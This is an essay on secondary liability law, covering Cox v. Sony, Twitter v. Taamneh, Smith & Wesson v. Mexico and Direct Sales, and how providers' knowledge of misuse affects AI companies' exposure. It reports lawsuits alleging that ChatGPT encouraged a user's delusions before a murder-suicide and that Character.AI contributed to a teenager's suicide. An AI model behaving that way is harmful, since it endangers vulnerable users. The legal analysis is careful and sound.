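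The case for requiring specific knowledge before a ban still holds when a provider can search its accounts easily, because a criminal and someone teaching a security class may use the same words. But easy search weakens the case for letting a provider with good aggregate evidence of misuse do nothing to find the accounts behind it. Section 512(m) rules out a general duty to monitor as a condition of the copyright safe harbor. It doesn't apply to fraud or hacking, so a legislature or court would have to decide separately whether to impose such a duty in those areas.

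Courts may also see willful blindness differently when searches are easy to run. eBay's search might have crashed its servers, which was enough to explain why the company didn't run it. If a provider could check 10,890 flagged accounts overnight and chooses not to, a jury may ask why. Privacy is a good answer if the provider already had a policy ruling out the check when the flags came in, but not if it adopted the policy afterwards. Under instructions like those in *Omega*, the jury could treat an unexplained choice as a deliberate failure to investigate. Under *Redbubble*, the same choice would probably be safe as long as no particular account had come to the provider's attention. Both are trademark cases, though, and a court hearing a phishing victim's claim would not have to follow either.

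## Cox v. Sony: repeat infringers and account termination

In the eBay and YouTube cases, the courts required knowledge of particular listings or clips. Cox Communications, an American internet provider with about 6 million subscribers, had knowledge almost that specific. In roughly two years, agents for the record companies sent Cox 163,148 notices, each giving the address of a connection that someone had used to share music illegally. Cox terminated the accounts of 32 subscribers. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion, but in March 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Cox.

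### What section 512(i) requires

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act has four safe harbors, which cover internet access, temporary storage, hosting and search. To qualify for any of them, a provider must have "adopted and reasonably implemented" a policy of terminating repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances" (section 512(i)). Hosts such as YouTube must also remove material when they receive a proper notice. Ochoa (2026) explains in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that access providers don't have to, because the material was never on their servers. A repeat-infringer policy was therefore the main condition that Cox, as an access provider, had to meet.

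The Act defines neither "repeat infringer" nor "appropriate circumstances". When the music publisher BMG sued Cox in 2014, Cox argued that a repeat infringer is someone whom a court has found liable more than once, a definition very few subscribers would ever have met. Judge Diana Gribbon Motz rejected this reading in the Fourth Circuit's *BMG Rights Management (US) LLC v. Cox Communications, Incorporated* (2018) and held that a repeat infringer is someone who infringes more than once. Congressional reports had said that people who repeatedly abuse their access should face a "realistic threat" of losing it, and a threat that begins only after several lost lawsuits would deter hardly anyone.

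Cox had a point, since a notice is only an accusation and an internet provider can't hold a trial. Motz accepted that accusations can be false and that providers need some flexibility in deciding whom to cut off. She didn't say how many notices should lead to termination, and didn't need to, because Cox had not enforced even its own rules.

### Thirteen notices

Cox's response to a notice depended on how many it had already counted against the subscriber.

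| Notice | What Cox did |
| --- | --- |
| 1st | Nothing |
| 2nd to 7th | Emailed a warning |
| 8th and 9th | Blocked everything but a warning page until the subscriber clicked to acknowledge it |
| 10th and 11th | Suspended service until the subscriber phoned a technician |
| 12th | Suspended service until the subscriber spoke to a specialized technician |
| 13th | Suspended service and considered termination |

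Cox never terminated anyone automatically. It counted at most one notice per subscriber per day and reset the count every six months, so a subscriber reached the last step only after drawing notices on 13 different days within that period. By comparison, Cox gave subscribers three strikes for using too much bandwidth. It also capped the number of copyright notices it processed each day from each owner or agent, and ignored the rest.

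At first, even termination had little effect. In 2009 Jason Zabek, who ran the team that handled violations, told his staff that they could reactivate customers terminated for copyright infringement, and that this was to be "an unwritten semi-policy". Reactivation reset the customer's count to zero. Zabek told one employee that a termination fulfilled Cox's obligation under the safe harbor, and that Cox could then "start over" and collect a few more weeks of payments.

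Until September 2012, Cox reactivated every subscriber it terminated for infringement. Then an employee wrote in an internal email that "we now terminate, for real", and terminations fell from an average of 15.5 a month to less than one. Over the next two years, Cox issued more than 500,000 warnings and temporary suspensions but terminated only 21 subscribers, at least 17 of whom had paid late or used too much bandwidth. One manager decided not to terminate a customer who had already had a final warning, noting that the customer paid over $400 a month.

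Cox argued that it lacked actual knowledge of its subscribers' infringement. Judge Motz replied that Cox had reactivated subscribers regardless of what it knew about them. A provider that terminates customers for show and then reinstates them all has not "reasonably implemented" a policy, so Cox lost the safe harbor.

### Why "should have known" was too low a standard

Without the safe harbor, Cox had to contest the contributory infringement claim on the merits. The trial judge told the jury that it could find Cox liable if Cox "knew or should have known" of infringement by its users, and the jury awarded BMG $25 million. The Fourth Circuit ordered a new trial because, Motz wrote, "should have known" describes negligence, and contributory copyright infringement requires at least willful blindness as defined in *Global-Tech*.

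Motz also thought the instruction too loose about what Cox had to know. The jury might have relied on data showing that some subscribers were infringing BMG's copyrights, without showing which ones. The court held that this kind of aggregate signal was not enough. A company with only such data knows that any given customer *may* infringe, but not that he is substantially certain to. She required knowledge specific enough that the defendant "could do something about it".

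An account-level signal could be enough to show intent. Motz imagined a company that rents out video recorders, learns that particular customers use theirs to infringe, and renews their leases anyway. The common law treats people as intending the results they know are substantially certain to follow from their acts, so a jury could presume that the company intended the infringement.

BMG also had strong evidence of willful blindness. Its agent, Rightscorp, monitored BitTorrent, a system for sharing files directly between users' computers, and emailed Cox notices about the connections being used. Each notice offered the subscriber a settlement for $20 or $30. Cox objected to these offers, and in 2011 it began deleting Rightscorp's notices unread. It never looked at any of the more than one million notices Rightscorp sent for BMG.

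### The billion-dollar verdict

Sony Music and other music companies sued Cox in 2018 over infringement in 2013 and 2014, when Cox did not qualify for the safe harbor. Their agent, MarkMonitor, had traced shared files to IP addresses, which only Cox could match to subscribers. The companies limited their case to subscribers with three or more notices.

Cox terminated more than 600,000 subscribers for not paying during the period in question, according to the Fourth Circuit's *Sony Music Entertainment v. Cox Communications, Incorporated* (2024). It terminated 32 for breaking its acceptable use policy, which covers more than copyright, so the number terminated for infringement may be lower still. Cox argued that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of identified infringement, which would mean it rarely needed to terminate anyone. But the figure comes from Cox's own brief and covers only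 detected infringement, so a subscriber who learned to hide their file sharing would presumably count as a success.

The jury found Cox liable for both contributory and vicarious infringement. It awarded $99,830.29 for each of 10,017 works, within the range of $750 to $150,000 for willful infringement. The odd amount suggests that the jurors first settled on a total of $1 billion and then divided it by the number of works.

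Vicarious liability applies to a company that profits directly from infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer. It doesn't require knowledge, so a company can be liable even if it had no sign of the infringement. Courts have long explained it by comparing a landlord with the owner of a dance hall. The landlord collects the same rent whether or not a tenant infringes, but a band that plays songs without permission brings the dance hall paying customers.

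The Fourth Circuit decided that Cox was more like the landlord, because subscribers paid a flat fee whatever they did online. Sony pointed out that about 13% of Cox's traffic was peer-to-peer file sharing, and that over 99% of this was infringing. Subscribers with 20 or more notices also paid more on average than those with one or two. The court replied that these subscribers might have wanted faster service for legal streaming, or had large households, and that nothing showed anyone had chosen Cox because it was lenient. Cox kept some infringers for their fees, but it would have earned the same fees if they had stopped infringing.

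The court upheld the verdict on contributory infringement. It said that lending a friend a hammer is innocent unless you know he will use it to break into a cash machine. Cox objected that a notice of past infringement doesn't prove that the same subscriber will infringe again. This was probably its best argument on knowledge, but the court refused to consider it because Cox had not raised it with the trial judge. The court ordered a new trial on damages alone because the jury's mistaken finding on vicarious liability might have inflated the award.

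### Knowledge is not intent

Both sides appealed, and the Supreme Court took only Cox's question about contributory liability. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices on March 25, 2026, held that a provider is liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider induced infringement or tailored its service to it. Serving a customer the provider knows is infringing is not enough. An account-level signal therefore does not create contributory copyright liability by itself, no matter how many notices the provider receives.

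Thomas built this rule on two earlier cases. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios sued Sony over the Betamax, an early home video recorder that some buyers used to copy programs illegally. The Court held by five votes to four that selling the recorder was lawful because it was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". The main one was recording a broadcast to watch later. The big sports leagues and the children's television host Mr. Rogers had testified that they didn't mind, and the Court considered it fair use even when the copyright owner did. (Sony won that case with the argument that defeated its music company 42 years later.)

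The defendants in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005) distributed file-sharing software that also had lawful uses. The Court held that a jury could find them liable for inducement because they had not tried to filter out infringing files, their advertising revenue grew with use of the software, and they had courted former users of Napster, a music-sharing service that shut down after losing in court. The Court added in a footnote that failing to filter would not have been enough on its own.

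Cox fell under neither rule because it had not promoted infringement, it had sent warnings and suspended accounts, and people use the internet for many lawful purposes.

Ochoa objects that the earlier cases established two ways of proving contributory infringement but did not rule out others. In *Grokster*, the Court said that the Betamax decision left room for other fault-based rules drawn from the common law. He also thinks Thomas overlooked the difference between a product and a service. Sony had no further dealings with a buyer after selling a recorder, while Cox served its subscribers every month and could stop serving them.

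This second objection is strong. When Sony sold a Betamax, it knew that some buyers would infringe but could not know which ones. Thomas applied a rule made for that situation to a company that had a list of accounts. He did have some support from a 1911 case about an unauthorized film of *Ben-Hur*, in which the Court said that a seller's "mere indifferent supposition or knowledge" that a buyer plans something unlawful does not make the seller responsible. But the Court said this in passing, since the film company had advertised the infringing use and lost.

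### Justice Sotomayor's household

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but disagreed with limiting liability to two kinds of proof. She would also have allowed claims for aiding and abetting, which means consciously helping a wrongful act succeed. Courts can sometimes infer the necessary intent from knowledge. For example, a man who gives someone a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot another person with it, can be liable even if he doesn't want anyone to get hurt.

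Sotomayor did not think Cox knew enough for that inference. She accepted that after three notices about a family's connection, Cox would know that someone was substantially certain to infringe over it again. But Cox would not know whether that person was a parent, a teenager or a neighbor with the Wi-Fi password, and she thought it unreasonable to conclude that Cox meant to help a person it couldn't identify. Identifying the infringer is even harder with university housing, hospitals and the regional internet providers that buy service from Cox and resell it to thousands of customers. She relied partly on recent decisions in favor of Twitter and the gun maker Smith & Wesson.

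The example shows that an account-level signal may not identify the person who infringed, but it is less clear that this should determine what Cox intended. Cox could stop the infringement without knowing who was responsible by cutting off the connection. The infringer's identity matters more to whether a cutoff is fair, since a whole family would lose internet access over what one person did. Ochoa, who prefers Sotomayor's approach, also considers losing internet access a disproportionate penalty for alleged infringement.

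### The incentive to terminate anyone

Sotomayor also warned that the majority had made the safe harbor obsolete. Congress had offered to protect internet providers from liability if they took reasonable steps against repeat infringers, but providers have little reason to take those steps if knowledge can never make them liable. She imagined a customer who tells a provider that he needs a new connection because the other provider in town cut him off after years of piracy. Under the majority's rule, the provider can sell him one without risking liability.

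Thomas answered that the safe harbor is only a defense. Section 512(l) supports him, because under it a provider's failure to qualify must not count against its other defenses. This is a good answer to the claim that the Act requires providers to terminate anyone. It doesn't address Sotomayor's concern about incentives, because providers have little reason to work to qualify for a defense against a claim that can't succeed. Cox's own lawyer conceded at oral argument that the safe harbor would do nothing under this rule.

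The effect should be smaller for hosts. Ochoa expects them to keep removing material when notified because the safe harbor also protects them from direct and vicarious liability, neither of which depends on intent. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) suggests that Congress might define contributory infringement in the statute or make some of the safe harbor's conditions mandatory.

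### How lower courts have applied the ruling

On April 6, 2026, the Supreme Court vacated a similar decision against another internet provider, Grande, and told the appeals court to reconsider it. Trial courts have since let some claims proceed that *Cox* might seem to rule out. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) describes two such rulings, both made at an early stage, when judges assume the plaintiff's allegations are true.

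In *Grecco v. Twitter*, a photographer said he had sent more than 100 takedown notices and Twitter had ignored them all. The judge let his claims proceed six days after the *Cox* decision, explaining in a footnote that Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. That is hard to reconcile with Thomas's opinion in *Cox*. Thomas did mention Cox's warnings, but he also wrote that liability cannot rest only on knowledge and "insufficient action", and ignoring notices doesn't encourage infringement the way Grokster's marketing did.

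*Nazemian v. NVIDIA* fits the new rule better. Authors alleged that NVIDIA gave customers scripts for downloading a dataset that contained pirated books. NVIDIA replied that its software toolkit had many lawful uses, but the judge considered the scripts separately and found it plausible that they had no lawful use. A company with a general-purpose service can therefore face a claim over one part of it.

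### Trademarks after Cox

The rule that Thomas rejected for copyright is almost the same as the "knows or has reason to know" part of the Supreme Court's *Inwood* test for trademarks. His opinion doesn't mention *Inwood*. *Rethinking Contributory Trademark Infringement After Cox Communications* (Bernstein, Bannigan and colleagues, 2026) argues that the trademark test is now in doubt. It reads the Betamax decision as making contributory infringement harder to prove for trademarks than for copyright. On that reading, if knowledge and inaction are not enough for copyright liability, they can hardly be enough for trademark liability.

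A court could answer that the Betamax decision also called copyright and trademark law fundamentally different, and that only the Supreme Court can overrule *Inwood*. Trademark law has its own purpose, which is to keep buyers from being misled.

Whether *Cox* governs trademarks matters a good deal for aggregate signals, because some trademark courts have been more demanding than the Second Circuit was in *Tiffany*. In a 2019 case, the eyewear company Luxottica had warned a mall's operators that unnamed subtenants might be selling fakes. The Eleventh Circuit held that a jury could reasonably expect the operators to take a quick look at 130 booths. If *Cox* governs trademarks, that reasoning fails, and even a marketplace that knows which seller is selling fakes could let the sales continue without contributory liability.

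Bernstein and colleagues describe no court that has gone that far. In *Pepaj v. Barcode*, decided in July 2026, a federal judge in Washington, D.C., dismissed a trademark claim against a commercial landlord. The judge said the court did not need to decide whether *Cox* applied, but added that the plaintiffs had not come close to satisfying it.

### AI companies invoke Cox

AI companies began citing the decision within weeks. Robertson (2026) reported in *AI companies lean on Cox opinion in seeking dismissal* that Nanonoble, a Singapore company, had asked a court to dismiss Disney's contributory infringement claim. Nanonoble and a Chinese company, operating as MiniMax, run Hailuo AI, which makes images and short videos.

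The judge refused in May 2026. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026), the companies had advertised Hailuo as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket" and filled their advertisements with the studios' characters. The judge held that this was enough to allege inducement. Midjourney, an image generation company facing copyright claims from Disney and Warner Bros., argued in an August 2026 brief that the studios had shown no clear and affirmative encouragement of infringement, according to MLex's *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims* (2026).

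OpenAI has gained the most from *Cox* so far. The New York Times, the Daily News and other publishers had claimed that OpenAI contributed to infringement by ChatGPT's users. After *Cox*, they dropped the claims based on "material contribution", the theory that had succeeded against Cox in the Fourth Circuit. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026) reports that the judge also stopped the Times and the Daily News from adding new contributory theories against Microsoft. Because the publishers dropped the original claims, the judge did not have to decide how *Cox* applies to a chatbot.

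The music publishers' case against Anthropic shows what plaintiffs had to allege before *Cox*. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) explains that the judge first dismissed the contributory and vicarious claims because they rested on what unidentified users might ask Claude to produce. The publishers then alleged that Anthropic knew Claude was giving users copyrighted lyrics and profited from it. Loeb & Loeb reported in October 2025 that the amended claims had survived. The website AI Musicpreneur has since reported that the contributory and vicarious claims are no longer in the case, which now concerns how Anthropic trained Claude.

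### Where an AI provider differs from Cox

Cox never saw what its subscribers were sharing and relied on outsiders like MarkMonitor, which could watch public file-sharing networks. An AI provider, by contrast, receives every request itself.

A provider's knowledge makes little difference under Thomas's rule. He mentioned that internet providers know little about their users, but his holding doesn't depend on it. A chatbot company could read every request for song lyrics and do nothing, and it would still have neither encouraged infringement nor built a service for it. Under Sotomayor's approach, the same company would be at greater risk of liability, because detailed knowledge of a particular user's activity could support an inference of intent. Her approach may also matter more outside copyright, because a court hearing a claim over a phishing scam, for example, would probably start from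 the ordinary law of aiding and abetting.

Under either opinion, it matters that an AI model writes the answer itself. Cox's subscribers copied files that already existed, and Cox only carried the data. Hailuo makes the picture, and the studios alleged that it often added costumes, backgrounds and other details that the prompt had not specified. If a court decides that the company behind Hailuo made the infringing copy, the company is a direct infringer, and *Cox* does not help it. A provider can reply that the user chose the character and asked for the picture, but that argument is weaker when the user typed three words and the model supplied everything else.

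An AI provider also has finer control than Cox, which could warn a household or cut it off but couldn't block one song. A chatbot can refuse one request and answer the next, so its provider can act on an account-level signal without closing the account. The concern that a family will lose an essential service over one person's conduct is therefore much weaker.

That control could hurt the provider in a claim for vicarious liability, which the Supreme Court did not address. The Fourth Circuit never decided whether Cox could supervise its subscribers, because Cox's flat fee was enough to defeat the claim. An AI provider can see more of what its users do than Cox could, and many developers pay it by the amount of text they process, so it earns a little from each infringing answer. In a 1963 case, a department store with a similar arrangement was held liable after taking a percentage of every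 bootleg record sold on its premises.

Like internet service, a general-purpose chatbot has many lawful uses, so it isn't tailored to infringement. After *Nazemian*, though, a plaintiff might target a single feature, such as a preset that draws one studio's characters. A tutoring app whose students all share one API account resembles the regional internet providers in Sotomayor's opinion, but the model's provider can refuse an unlawful request without knowing which student sent it.

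## Twitter and Smith & Wesson: aiding unidentified wrongdoers

In *Cox*, Justice Sotomayor relied on two decisions on aiding and abetting, one about Twitter in 2023 and the other about Smith & Wesson in 2025. Both concerned companies that knew criminals were using their products, and the Court ruled unanimously for the company each time.

### The nightclub attack

In 2017 Abdulkadir Masharipov attacked the Reina nightclub in Istanbul for ISIS and killed 39 people. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google, which owns YouTube. They relied on the Justice Against Sponsors of Terrorism Act of 2016, which allows suits against anyone who "aids and abets, by knowingly providing substantial assistance", an act of international terrorism.

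The family said the companies had known for years that ISIS was recruiting, raising money and spreading propaganda on their sites. The companies sold advertising alongside ISIS posts, their algorithms recommended the posts to people likely to be interested, and they removed too few of them. But in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court noted that the family had not alleged that anyone used the sites to plan the attack. The family also didn't allege that Masharipov had a social media account.

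The 2016 Act doesn't define aiding and abetting, but Congress named a 1983 decision, *Halberstam v. Welch*, as the proper framework. The facts of that case, which are very unlike those of a social network, are recounted in *How Civil Aiding and Abetting Liability for Terrorist Activities Applies to Social Media Companies* (Parr, 2024). Bernard Welch left home for about four hours most evenings to burgle houses. His partner, Linda Hamilton, kept the books for the business that sold what he stole, deposited buyers' checks in her own name and falsified tax records. During one burglary, Welch shot and killed Michael Halberstam. Hamilton wasn't there and didn't know about the killing, but the court held her liable for it.

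The *Halberstam* test has three elements:

1. The person whom the defendant helped committed a wrongful act that caused an injury.
2. The defendant was generally aware of playing a role in illegal activity.
3. The defendant knowingly and substantially assisted the wrongful act.

Courts decide whether help was substantial by looking at the nature of the wrongful act, the amount and duration of the help, whether the defendant was present, and the defendant's state of mind and relationship with the wrongdoer. Someone who helps with one wrong is also liable for other wrongs that foreseeably result from it, which is why Hamilton was liable for a killing even though her help was bookkeeping.

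Alassaf's family satisfied the first two elements because ISIS had committed the attack and the companies knew they were playing some role in what ISIS did. The third element, "knowing and substantial" assistance, decided the case. Justice Thomas, writing for the Court, drew on older case law to read it as requiring "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the wrong. Courts consider what a defendant knew together with how much it helped, so a defendant who gave only slight help must have more clearly meant to help.

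A critique in Lawfare argues that the Court thereby replaced the framework Congress had chosen with a new one. Congress had also said it wanted to give victims the "broadest possible basis" for suing, which is hard to reconcile with such a demanding test. But the *Halberstam* court had warned later courts to adapt its elements and factors rather than treat them as fixed.

### Algorithms and inaction

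Thomas thought creating a social network was no more culpable than creating email or cell phones. The recommendation algorithms did not change this, because they matched ISIS videos with interested viewers just as they would match cooking videos. The companies had given ISIS no special treatment or encouragement. That left their failure to remove enough accounts and posts, which Thomas called "passive nonfeasance". A company can be liable for aiding and abetting through inaction only if the plaintiff makes a strong showing of both help and guilty knowledge.

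He also worried about how far the claim would extend. It did not connect the companies to the Reina attack in particular, so if they had aided that attack, they had also aided every ISIS attack anywhere in the world.

One allegation came closer to account-level knowledge. The family said Google had reviewed and approved ISIS videos for a program that shares advertising revenue with uploaders. The Court rejected this too, because the family did not specify how much money ISIS received, how many accounts Google approved or what the videos showed. Better evidence on those points could have made this a much harder case for Google.

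The Court also saw no reason to think that the companies carefully screened posts before letting users upload them. Some AI providers do screen messages, so a victim could argue that a provider which checks a request and then answers it was not merely passive. I expect that argument to fail if the classifier missed the request, but it is much stronger if a reviewer read the conversation, understood it and left the account open.

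### Was there a duty to cut off ISIS?

The family had identified no duty requiring a communications service to cut off customers after discovering that they were using it illegally. This part of the decision applies to account-level signals as well as aggregate ones, because it covers a company that has discovered what particular customers are doing.

As Parr points out, the Court accepted that such a duty may exist in some situations and left them for later cases. But it said that even a duty to remove ISIS would not have turned "distant inaction" into substantial assistance with the Reina attack. A legislature could therefore penalize a company for failing to close an account without that failure making the company an accomplice to the user's crimes.

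In some AI cases, the service is much more closely connected to the crime. No one showed that Masharipov had used Twitter, whereas an AI provider's records may contain the email that tricked the victim. The provider can still argue that it only failed to act, but not that its service had nothing to do with the crime.

### Guns, dealers and a list of twelve names

Mexico has a single gun store, and its government says as many as 90% of the guns recovered at Mexican crime scenes came from the United States. In 2021 Mexico sued seven American gun makers. The federal Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act bars most suits against gun companies over other people's crimes. It has an exception for companies that knowingly violate gun laws, so Mexico argued that the makers had aided and abetted illegal sales by gun dealers.

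Gun makers sell to distributors, who sell to dealers, who sell to the public. In *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Mexico said that a small minority of dealers made most of the sales to traffickers, and that the makers knew which dealers these were but kept supplying them for profit. Justice Elena Kagan had "little doubt" that some illegal sales took place and that the makers knew it, but the complaint did not identify a single sale or name the dealers. She concluded that Mexico had plausibly shown only that the makers knew some unidentified dealers were breaking the law. An ordinary merchant does not become an accomplice to every misuse of his goods just because he knows misuse will happen "in some fraction of cases".

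Kagan also accepted that the makers could do more to find the rogue dealers and cut off their supply. Mexico had accused them of a "see-no-evil, hear-no-evil, speak-no-evil approach", which sounds much like willful blindness, but she treated their lack of controls as a failure to act, like Twitter's. By the same reasoning, a provider that knows 0.1% of its accounts are misusing the service, and could find them but doesn't try, has not aided and abetted the misuse. That is more lenient than *Omega*, where a jury could hold a landlord liable for deliberately failing to investigate his tenants.

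Mexico might have lost even if it had named the rogue dealers. Kagan thought it "far from clear" that selling to a known rogue dealer on the same terms as to everyone else could ever be aiding and abetting.

Mexico cited a 2010 *Washington Post* article naming the 12 dealers that had sold the most guns recovered at crime scenes in Mexico. Kagan gave the list little weight because, as the article said, a dealer could be on it because of its location or sales volume. Suppose one dealer sells 10,000 guns and 1% reach Mexican crime scenes, while another sells 500 and 10% do. The first dealer sold 100 of the recovered guns and the second sold 50, so the first ranks higher even though each gun from the second is ten times as likely to reach a crime scene. AI providers face the same problem when they rank accounts by number of flags, since a tutoring app with 50,000 students will collect more flags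 than a lone scammer.

Mexico also argued that the makers had designed some guns, such as a Colt pistol with an image of the revolutionary Emiliano Zapata, to appeal to cartels. The Court answered that many law-abiding people may like these guns too.

### Pervasive, systemic and culpable assistance

Under both decisions, a plaintiff doesn't always have to identify a specific crime. A company can be liable for aiding a whole category of wrongdoing if its assistance was "pervasive, systemic, and culpable". Kagan said that the generality of Mexico's accusation was "not necessarily fatal", but that it raised the burden of proof. The Court in *Taamneh* gave *Halberstam* as an example of this kind of liability, because Hamilton's role in Welch's business was so systemic and intentional that she aided each of his crimes.

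Both opinions also cite *Direct Sales v. United States*, a 1943 criminal case about a mail-order drug wholesaler in Buffalo, New York. One of the wholesaler's customers, Dr. John Tate, practiced in Calhoun Falls, South Carolina, a community of about 2,000 people. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, an average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year. In the last six months of 1939, Direct Sales sent Tate 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month. At 6,000 a month, he was receiving an average doctor's yearly supply every day. He sold the tablets to addicts and dealers.

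Direct Sales had encouraged large orders. It gave 50% discounts on narcotics and for some time listed morphine in lots of up to 5,000 tablets, when many competitors listed no more than 100. In 1936 the Bureau of Narcotics warned the company that convicted doctors had been using it as a source. The company stopped listing the largest lots and limited Tate to 1,000 tablets per order, but let him keep ordering. In 1939 he asked for 1,000 half-grain and 100 quarter-grain tablets on one form. The company sent the half-grain tablets and told him to reorder the others separately, with a red sticker suggesting he anticipate future needs and take advantage of the discounts. Three days later he ordered another 1,000.

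The Court upheld the company's conviction for conspiring with Tate. The company must have known from the quantities that he was selling illegally, and its sales methods helped to show that it intended to cooperate with him. Quantity alone might not have been enough. In a footnote, the Court allowed "fairly broad latitude" for a seller that keeps supplying a customer it knows to be a lawbreaker but does nothing to stimulate the purchases.

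In this case, the Court compared the orders of one identified customer, Tate, with those of an average doctor, which is an account-level signal. The opinion also contains an aggregate signal: about 27% of 204 convicted doctors had been customers of Direct Sales, although doctors could choose from more than 1,350 wholesalers. This suggested that the company attracted crooked doctors, but it could not have shown that Tate was one of them.

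Hamilton also knew whom she was helping. So both examples show that a defendant can be liable without knowing about each crime, but not that it can be liable without knowing who the criminal is. That kind of liability would probably be easiest to establish for a service that hardly anyone uses lawfully. If a company used a forum for fraudsters to sell a model with its safeguards removed, it might never learn a customer's name, but it would have trouble claiming to be an ordinary merchant. A general-purpose chatbot with 0.1% misuse is very different, because nearly all of its use is legitimate.

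The product matters too. The Court in *Direct Sales* distinguished morphine and machine guns from sugar and cans, which sellers in an earlier case supplied to illegal distillers. A huge order for morphine can prove that the buyer is breaking the law, while a huge order for sugar may just come from a candy maker. Most AI output is closer to sugar. An API account that writes 300 times as many emails as a typical customer may belong to an airline. But if the emails all impersonate a bank, and the provider's sales staff offer the customer a bulk discount after the safety team warns them, the case looks much more like *Direct Sales*.

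### What companies did once they knew

Several lower courts have considered claims under the 2016 terrorism law against companies with an identified customer or partner. The table, drawn from Parr, describes the conduct as the plaintiffs alleged it. The first two rulings came before *Taamneh* and the other three after.

| Company | Customer or partner | What the company did | Ruling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
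| HSBC (2019) | A Saudi bank with ties to al-Qaeda | Provided banking services and helped it avoid US monitoring, then ended the relationship ten months before the attacks | Claim failed |
| Habib Bank (2022) | The same Saudi bank | Put known terrorists or their affiliates on a list for lighter checks, and twice promised regulators reforms | Claim could proceed |
| MTN (2023) | A front for Iran's Revolutionary Guard | Entered a joint venture, hid the agreement behind a codename and evaded US sanctions | Claim could proceed |
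| Huawei's US company (2023) | Three fronts for the same group | Contracted to obtain embargoed US technology | Claim failed |
| Standard Chartered (2023) | A fertilizer company whose product went into bombs | Made a loan to expand production after a US government warning | Claim could proceed |

Identifying the customer was not enough in any of these cases. The HSBC court thought the bank showed it had not knowingly taken on a role in the attacks by ending the relationship, so acting on a signal from a single account can protect a company later. US officials gave Standard Chartered evidence that one customer, the fertilizer company, supplied material for 80% of the homemade bombs used against American troops in Afghanistan. Direct Sales could have worked out a similar statistic about Tate. Standard Chartered then financed increased production of the explosive ingredient, which is much worse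 than leaving an account open.

Huawei's case shows how much the details matter. Like MTN, Huawei allegedly evaded US sanctions, but the plaintiffs did not say how much help it had given, and its conduct seemed aimed at avoiding the government's attention.

### Negligence and other claims

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined the *Taamneh* opinion but wrote separately to call it "narrow in important respects" and to caution that the general principles the Court had drawn on "do not necessarily translate to other contexts". Two years later the Court applied those principles to gun sales, and Jackson agreed with that result too. *Justices reject Mexico's suit against gun manufacturers* (Howe, 2025) quotes her objection that Mexico had not identified the dealers who supposedly broke the law.

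Both decisions are about aiding and abetting, though, and a victim can sue on other grounds. Mexico mostly claimed negligence, alleging that the gun makers had failed to take reasonable care to prevent trafficking. It turned to aiding and abetting only because the gun statute blocked those claims. That statute protects only the gun industry, so someone suing an AI provider can claim negligence directly.

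An aggregate signal is more useful in a negligence case, because it can show that harm was foreseeable even if the provider didn't know who would cause it. The victim would still have to persuade a court that the provider owed a duty of care to someone its user harmed, and neither *Taamneh* nor *Smith & Wesson* settles that. Product liability focuses instead on whether the product was defective.

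Plaintiffs are already making such claims against OpenAI. One suit concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly encouraged his delusions. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* lists negligence and failure to warn among the claims. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause the case, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling was about whether the federal case should give way to related cases in state court, so it is little evidence of whether the claims have merit.

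### Google and Character.AI

A federal court in Florida applied *Taamneh* in a lawsuit over an AI app in May 2025. Megan Garcia had sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She said he had become addicted to Character.AI, an app for talking to chatbots that play characters. Her suit named the app's developer, Character Technologies, and Google, which had supplied the developer with cloud computing.

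In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), the judge let the aiding-and-abetting claim against Google proceed. The claim required actual knowledge, not just negligence or recklessness. Garcia alleged that Google's own employees had studied the dangers of LaMDA, the language model on which she said Character.AI was built. The judge held that, if this was true, Google could plausibly have known that Character Technologies was distributing a defective product. On substantial assistance, Google's service differed from Twitter's, which was open to everyone, because Google offered its service only to sophisticated customers and had adapted it to Character Technologies' needs.

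The judge relied partly on cases about banks. A bank that disregards red flags on a customer's account does not have actual knowledge of fraud. But in a case against Wells Fargo, the bank's investigator looked into a fraudster's accounts and quickly found unusual activity, which helped support a claim that the bank knew about the fraud. An AI provider that reviews a suspicious account takes on the same risk if it then does nothing.

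Two trade groups, NetChoice and Chamber of Progress (2025), supported Google's request for an early appeal. They argued that Character Technologies had merely chosen and configured tools that Google offered to many businesses, and that under the judge's reasoning almost any cloud or payment company could face similar suits. They are right that customization is common, since nearly every large business customer configures its cloud services. But the claim against Google also rested on what it allegedly knew about the underlying model, and a payment company would not usually have that kind of knowledge about its customers' products.

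The evidence of Google's knowledge may be weaker than it looked at this early stage of the case. The Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* notes that the judge could not consider any fixes made after Google's employees raised their concerns. Google might have believed those fixes had solved the problem.

Google knew which company it was helping, so the ruling doesn't make AI providers responsible for unidentified users. It matters more for a provider that adapts its model for a particular developer after its own tests show that the developer's product is dangerous. An anonymous subscriber who gets the same chatbot as everyone else is much more like an ISIS supporter with a Twitter account.

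## Statutes that set duties for repeat offenders and for overall risk

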